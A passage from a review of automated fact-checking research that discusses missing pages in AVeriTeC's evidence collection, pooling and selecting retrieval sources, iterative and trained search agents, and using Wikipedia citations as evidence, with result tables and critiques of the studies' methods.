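According to the 2024 contest paper, the collection is "guaranteed" to include the annotated evidence, but Pavlíček and colleagues found every cited page for only 39 of 99 training claims. They found some of the pages for another 27 claims and none for the remaining 33.

Pavlíček and colleagues don't explain the gaps, but there are four plausible causes:

- **The scraper failed.** A page that yields no text has no passages, and Pavlíček and colleagues tracked the cited pages through their passages. Papelo's count of badly scraped pages in the development claims points the same way, and so does the 2026 collection. The 100 claims in their study also have an average of 728 documents each, well below the 955 that the organisers report for the whole collection, as one would expect if empty pages had dropped out. Training claims may simply have fewer pages,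 however.
- **The page had gone.** The training claims date from August 2020 or earlier, and the organisers built the collection for a contest in 2024. Schlichtkrull and colleagues had foreseen that pages would disappear and saved every cited page in the Internet Archive when they made the dataset, so lost pages should be recoverable.
- **The addresses didn't match.** Pavlíček and colleagues matched pages by web address. If the annotators cited an archived copy or an address that redirects, the page could be in the collection under another address.
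- **The organisers removed it.** Their clean-up after the 2024 contest took out fact-checking articles. If such articles supplied about 6% of the 282 answers for these claims, as in the development set, the clean-up could explain at most 17 of the 60 claims with a missing page.

Scraping failures are probably the main cause, because they alone could account for numbers this large and other teams have seen them. Looking up the missing addresses in the Internet Archive would show how many pages had disappeared and how many the scraper had failed to read.

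Missing pages made little difference to the verdicts of Pavlíček and colleagues' checker. It got 13 of the 39 claims with complete collections right (33%) and 23 of the 60 others (38%), a negligible difference with so few claims. The checker seldom found the cited pages even when the collection held them, so missing pages might hurt a stronger checker more. In the contests, a missing page can lower the score even when the verdict is right, because the score depends on how well the evidence matches the annotators' own.

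### What a saved collection keeps and loses

A saved collection lets different teams test their checkers on the same evidence and lets one team change a single part of its checker without paying for new searches. Scores are comparable only if they come from the same copy. The organisers rebuilt AVeriTeC's collection after the 2024 contest, so scores from the old and new copies aren't based on the same set of pages.

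It also preserves results that nobody will be able to fetch again once Google closes the search service behind the 2026 collection.

A saved copy mainly limits the ways a checker can reach an answer. An annotator may refute a claim with official statistics, while an automated checker might look for the speech that the claim misquotes. If the organisers ran no queries about the speech when they built the copy, the system finds nothing, and its designers may wrongly conclude that it asked bad questions. Ullrich and Drchal plan to add live search to their winning system so that it works on real-world claims.

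The saved pages also stop at the date of the claim. This suits a test, which should reflect what a checker could have found at the time, but not a reader who wants to know whether an old claim is true today. A claim that appeared this morning has no collection at all, so someone would have to search the web to build one, without the annotators' questions and answers that shaped AVeriTeC's.

A team that wants to test live search can save the pages its own checker retrieves. This keeps the annotators' help out of the evidence, but the team has to search again whenever it changes how the checker writes queries.

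## Does it help to combine sources or let the checker choose?

Giving the checker several sources instead of one raises accuracy slightly on average, but it can lower accuracy by seven to ten points on claims that one source already handles well. Letting the checker pick a single source works about as well if it picks once for a set of similar claims, and less well if it picks again for every claim. Repeated searching has seldom improved the verdicts of models not trained for it.

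### Pooling four sources

Stammbach and colleagues pooled their four sources by taking the five best documents from each, scoring every sentence in them, and passing the five highest-scoring sentences to the verdict model. They also had the checker choose one source by a method explained below. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Claims | Best single source | All four pooled | One source chosen per set | One source chosen per claim |
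|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 74 (Wikipedia) | 75 | 74 | 75 |
| SciFact | 60 (abstracts) | 59 | 60 | 61 |
| Climate-FEVER | 45 (abstracts) | 47 | 43 | 46 |
| Debates | 26 (Google) | 21 | 26 | 18 |
| Search queries | 61 (Google) | 54 | 61 | 50 |
| Fool Me Twice | 40 (Google) | 41 | 40 | 39 |
| Average | 51 | 50 | 51 | 48 |

Pooling averaged 50%, against 47% for Google alone. It never beat the best single source by more than two points, so it is mainly useful when you don't know which source suits the claims. The small gain on FEVER came from claims for which Google returned the Wikipedia page that BM25 had missed.

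The loss on the search queries is harder to accept, because the pool contained everything Google had returned. One SciFact claim shows how extra text can hurt. It states that transplanting a patient's own mesenchymal stem cells causes more opportunistic infections than treatment with anti-interleukin-2 receptor antibodies. With abstracts alone, the top-scoring sentence came from a 2012 trial in kidney transplant patients, which found a lower risk of these infections with the stem cells, and the checker correctly returned "refuted". In the pooled version, Google snippets from two other papers scored highest. They mention kidney transplants, anti-IL-2 antibodies and opportunistic infections but never compare the antibodies with stem cells, and the checker returned "not enough information".

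The selection model scores each sentence separately, so its scores don't reflect whether another sentence already settles the claim. Any text that uses the same terms as the claim competes for the five places. Even if the trial sentence remained among the five, the verdict model had to process it alongside four that neither supported nor refuted the claim.

The search-query claims show the same pattern. Per 100 claims, the checker left 9 true and 8 false ones undecided with Google alone, and 15 true and 11 false ones with the pool.

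### Choosing a source by its evidence score

Stammbach and colleagues chose among sources without having to label any claims. For each source, they took the selection model's highest sentence score per claim, averaged these scores over a set of claims, and used the source with the highest average. On SciFact, they chose abstracts, which averaged 0.54, compared with 0.41 for Google, 0.16 for Wikipedia and 0.10 for the New York Times.

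The choice matched the best single source on five of the six sets. It missed on Climate-FEVER, where abstracts and the newspaper tied at 0.33 and the table uses the newspaper's result. The FEVER entry is doubtful because the reported accuracy is Wikipedia's, although Google had the higher average (0.57 against 0.55). Following the rule strictly would lower the overall average from 51% to about 50%.

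Across the 24 combinations of claim set and source, the evidence score had a correlation of 0.49 with accuracy, while the BM25 score of the best document had almost none (−0.05). Research abstracts had the highest BM25 score on all six sets, tied with Wikipedia on one, probably because a collection of 77 million documents will contain one that shares a claim's words, whatever the subject.

The evidence score is better at ranking sources than at showing whether any of them is good enough. Its highest value in the experiment, 0.59, was for Google on the debate statements, where the checker got 26% right. Its lowest was 0.02, for Google on Climate-FEVER. The web has many pages about climate change, so a score near zero suggests something went wrong with those searches. If so, Google's average of 47% is too low and the advantage of pooling is smaller than it looks.

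Choosing a source separately for each claim averaged 48%. Stammbach and colleagues attribute this partly to overconfidence, because the checker gave verdicts on claims it should have left undecided. Overconfidence doesn't explain the sets where this method did worse than choosing once per set. The debates and Fool Me Twice contain no claims labelled "not enough information", and on the search queries the checker left 20 true claims per 100 undecided instead of 9. Noise in the scores is a likelier explanation. Picking the highest of four scores for one claim favours whichever source the model happens to overrate, while choosing once per set averages the scores over hundreds of claims, which evens this out.

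### Merging Wikipedia, PubMed and Google

In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner kept an equal number of sentences from each source. This prevents Google results from displacing PubMed results, but a source with nothing useful still supplies its share of the evidence.

They also had a language model write a negated version of each claim, and the program searched every source for both versions. The idea is that a search for a false claim tends to return pages that repeat it, while a search for its negation may find pages that contradict it.

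Neither of the two published examples of negation contradicts the original claim. The model turned "A deficiency of vitamin B12 increases homocysteine" into a statement that a surplus decreases it, and both can be true. It turned the claim that 5% of deaths around birth are due to low birth weight into the claim that 95% are not, which means the same thing. The extra search may therefore work more like a search for a paraphrase of the claim than a search for opposing evidence. The formula for merging the two sets of results keeps only sentences that exactly one of the searches found. If the program follows it, it discards sentences that both searches found, which are often the most relevant.

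Adding a search for the negated claim usually helped a little. Averaged over five language models and four benchmarks, accuracy rose by 1.7 points with Google, 0.8 with PubMed and 0.1 with Wikipedia. Nobody tested whether a second search using an ordinary paraphrase of the claim would have done as well.

The paper's summary table overstates the benefit of merging on SciFact because it compares merged evidence from both searches with single sources searched using only the original claim. Merging appears to help four of the five models in that comparison, but it helps only two when the single sources also use both searches. The table below uses both searches throughout and shows the five models' average accuracy in percent. The last column counts the models for which merging beat their best single source.

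| Claims | Wikipedia | PubMed | Google | All three merged | Models that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 42 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 2 of 5 |
| AVeriTeC | 31 | 23 | 43 | 48 | 4 of 5 |
| LIAR | 23 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 0 of 5 |
| PubHealth | 31 | 29 | 50 | 50 | 2 of 5 |

The Wikipedia figure for SciFact excludes Llama 3.3 because the results listed for that model are identical to its AVeriTeC results, which is probably a copying error.

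Over all 20 pairings of model and benchmark, accuracy averaged 47% with merged evidence and 48% with Google alone. The gain on AVeriTeC comes mainly from two models, Llama 3.1 (13 points) and Mistral (8 points). It is hard to interpret because about 60% of AVeriTeC's training claims are refuted, so a model that simply became more likely to answer "refuted" would gain accuracy. Macro F1 would show whether that happened, but the increases that Biswas and Uzuner describe as F1 gains are ratios of accuracies. On LIAR, every model lost between 9 and 12 points. Wikipedia and PubMed contain little about what a politician said in a speech, and with an equal share for each source, they may have supplied about two thirds of the evidence.

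### Measuring disagreement between sources

A checker can show the user where sources differ instead of merging them. Biswas and Uzuner had each model judge the claim once per source and recorded the logarithm of the probability it gave to its chosen label (−0.11 for a probability of 0.9, −0.92 for 0.4). They treat similar values as agreement between sources and widely spread values as disagreement.

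By itself, this measure can miss the most serious conflicts. If a model labels a claim "supported" with a probability of 0.9 using Google's evidence and "refuted" with 0.9 using PubMed's, the spread is zero, so the labels have to be compared as well. Biswas and Uzuner do this in charts that group claims by how many sources led to the same label. Confidence was highest when all three sources agreed and lowest when none did, with a clearer separation on SciFact and PubHealth than on LIAR.

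That is expected. The charts show only confidence, but users most need to know how often the verdict is right when the sources agree. On political claims, agreement might just mean that all three sources lacked the evidence.

### Checkers that decide when to search

A checker can also decide whether to search again. FIRE, a program by Xie and colleagues, gives a verdict if the model is confident enough and otherwise runs another search. After a fixed number of rounds, it must give a verdict.

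The models tended to repeat nearly the same query. Ending the search when two consecutive queries or results were almost identical cut the search cost for 631 claims from $0.44 to $0.29 without making the verdicts worse. Prompting for more varied queries didn't help.

Xie and colleagues also ran FIRE with search switched off. With GPT-4o, searching raised the F1 score for false claims from 57% to 68% on FacTool-QA, which seems to contain rarer facts, but lowered it by two or three points on the other two sets. The smaller GPT-4o-mini did better with search on all three. FIRE decides whether to search based on the model's own estimate of its confidence, which depends on the prompt. When the researchers barred GPT-4o-mini from writing out its reasoning, its confidence fell and the cost of searching for 559 claims rose from $0.20 to $0.59, with no overall improvement. Of the 135 wrong verdicts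 they examined, 16 came from false facts in a model's memory, which skipping the search leaves uncorrected.

More elaborate search procedures have done little for a small model. Pavlíček and colleagues used their 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare a single search with three such procedures, on both the full Wikipedia copy and AVeriTeC's saved pages. In the "gate", the model checks whether the evidence is sufficient and can request more. In the "ledger", it first writes up to three questions, then follows up on those left unanswered. The tool agent chooses its own search method, reads passages and decides when to finish.

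| Procedure | FEVER (%) | FEVER 2.0 (%) | AVeriTeC (%) | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 62 | 57 | 36 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Gate | 65 | 56 | 34 | 2.3–2.7 |
| Ledger | 63 | 57 | 37 | 4.6 |
| Tool agent | 66 | 52 | 42 | 7.7–10.9 |

Most of these differences are no larger than chance variation. When the researchers reran the single search with the same settings, it scored 66%, 52% and 38%. In a later run under steadier server conditions, the gate gained one to four points, but the ledger and the agent again showed no clear gain. With about 100 claims per benchmark, a real improvement of a few points could go unnoticed, so the researchers also tested the agent on 714 new Wikipedia claims. They still found no clear gain.

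The agent found the complete annotated evidence for 48 of the 66 true or false FEVER claims but kept it for only 43. A single search returned it for 54.

### Training a model to search

A model may need to learn how to search for evidence. In *OpenFC*, Wang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to choose whether to think further, search, open a page or give a verdict. It could make at most 30 searches and page visits per claim.

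The training had two stages. First, a larger model worked through claims step by step while GPT-5.1 reviewed each step and corrected it if necessary before the program carried it out. The researchers kept 4,361 of these worked examples, all with the right verdict and more than three searches or page visits, and trained the small model to imitate them. The second stage was reinforcement learning on claims that the small model couldn't yet solve reliably. A correct verdict earned 1 point, and efficient searching earned a bonus of up to 0.15. The bonus halved for every two steps beyond the shortest successful attempt. If the shortest took five steps, an attempt that took nine earned a quarter of the bonus. Attempts with three steps or fewer earned no bonus, so the model wouldn't learn to stop too early.

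The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks that supplied the training claims (AVeriTeC, SciFact and QuanTemp++, which contains claims about numbers) and on three that didn't (Climate-FEVER, HealthFC and ClaimPlus, which contains recent claims).

| Checker | Benchmarks used in training (%) | Other benchmarks (%) | Searches and page visits per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 with tools, before training | 59 | 42 | 2.3 |
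| OpenFC | 84 | 57 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's own search | 74 | 56 | Not reported |

OpenFC's lead on the first three benchmarks may come partly from having learned how each one assigns its labels, although the test claims were not in the training data. On unfamiliar benchmarks, it was level with the far larger GPT-5.4. The second stage raised the model's average over all six benchmarks from 58% to 70%, while its steps per claim fell from 9.9 to 9.1, so more searching doesn't explain the improvement. On QuanTemp++, the share of exactly repeated searches and page visits fell from 8% to 0.2%.

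Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 with and without search, and the results suggest that search is worth using only for some claims. Search raised accuracy from 53% to 77% on AVeriTeC, from 44% to 65% on QuanTemp++ and from 51% to 67% on ClaimPlus. It made no difference on SciFact and lowered accuracy on Climate-FEVER (49% to 46%) and HealthFC (61% to 56%). Fact-checkers had already published verdicts on the AVeriTeC and ClaimPlus claims, so leakage may account for some of the gain there.

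### Sending each claim to a suitable source

If abstracts suit scientific claims and the web suits everyday ones, a model could read the claim and pick the source itself. Yang (2026) tested such a system with GPT-5.4 in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, prompting the model to start with a web search, add the paper collections arXiv and Semantic Scholar for claims about research, and run code for claims it can check by computation. After at most eight rounds, the model confirms or refutes the claim or answers "uncertain".

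On 95 claims, the system gave 87 correct verdicts and two wrong ones, and abstained on six. The same model got 93 right with plain web search and 92 with no tools. The claims were too easy to show any benefit from choosing a source, and most of the system's evidence came from the web. Unlike the other versions, the system could also abstain, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of choosing a source.

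*Veracity* (2025) describes an open-source checker whose model makes the simpler choice of whether a claim needs a web search. The user sees a reliability score from 0 to 100%, the model's explanation, and the sources with their average credibility rating.

A checker that switches sources may also need to switch search methods, because a method that works well on one source can do worse on another. Usmanova and colleagues compared TF-IDF with the dense retrieval in Ullrich and Drchal's contest-winning checker. On SciFact's abstracts, the dense method placed 73% of the annotated evidence in its top five results, compared with 22% for TF-IDF. On AVeriTeC's web documents, TF-IDF did better, with 13% compared with 7% for the dense method.

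### From the encyclopedia to the pages it cites

A checker can take a middle route between Wikipedia and the open web by finding the subject's Wikipedia article and then reading the pages it cites. These references work like a long list of approved sources, since an editor chose each one to support a particular statement.

The weakness of this route is that many Wikipedia references don't support the text that cites them. Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI*, built SIDE, a system to find such references and suggest better ones. SIDE searches a copy of the web saved in August 2019, with 134 million pages. One model turns the sentence and its surroundings into a keyword query for BM25, and another performs dense retrieval. A third model then scores how well each passage supports the sentence, and each page receives the score of its best passage.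 If a page scores higher than the existing reference, SIDE suggests it as a replacement.

The scoring model learned from Wikipedia to rank editors' references above other search results. In a test limited to references in the saved copy, it ranked the editors' choice first almost half the time. For the tenth of references that SIDE rated least likely to support their sentences, human raters preferred its suggestion 70% of the time. However, the raters often disagreed with one another (Fleiss' kappa was 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement) and saw only one passage from each page. SIDE also assumes that the sentence is true and looks only for support, so a claim checker would need to search for pages that refute it as well.

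*Countering Disinformation by Finding Reliable Sources*, by Przybyła, Borkowski and Kaczyński, describes a program that finds Wikipedia sentences resembling a claim and lists the works those sentences cite, without opening the works themselves. It uses 50 million citations to 24 million books, papers and web pages, extracted from a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. For the claim that smoking tobacco is good for your health, the list included a paper on pipe smoking and death from cancer and a study of nicotine in rats.

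The method worked much better on Wikipedia's own sentences than on claims people had written. On a scale where 1 means all the right works are at the top of the list, the best version scored 0.27 on Wikipedia sentences, 0.07 on true FEVER claims and 0.05 on false ones. These scores are somewhat too low because only the works cited beside the annotated evidence counted as right. False claims are probably harder because the sentence that refutes a claim may not resemble it closely.

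Neither system gives verdicts, so these experiments don't show whether reading the cited pages leads to more accurate verdicts than reading Wikipedia. An automated checker could read only some of the works on such a list, because many are books or articles without free online text.
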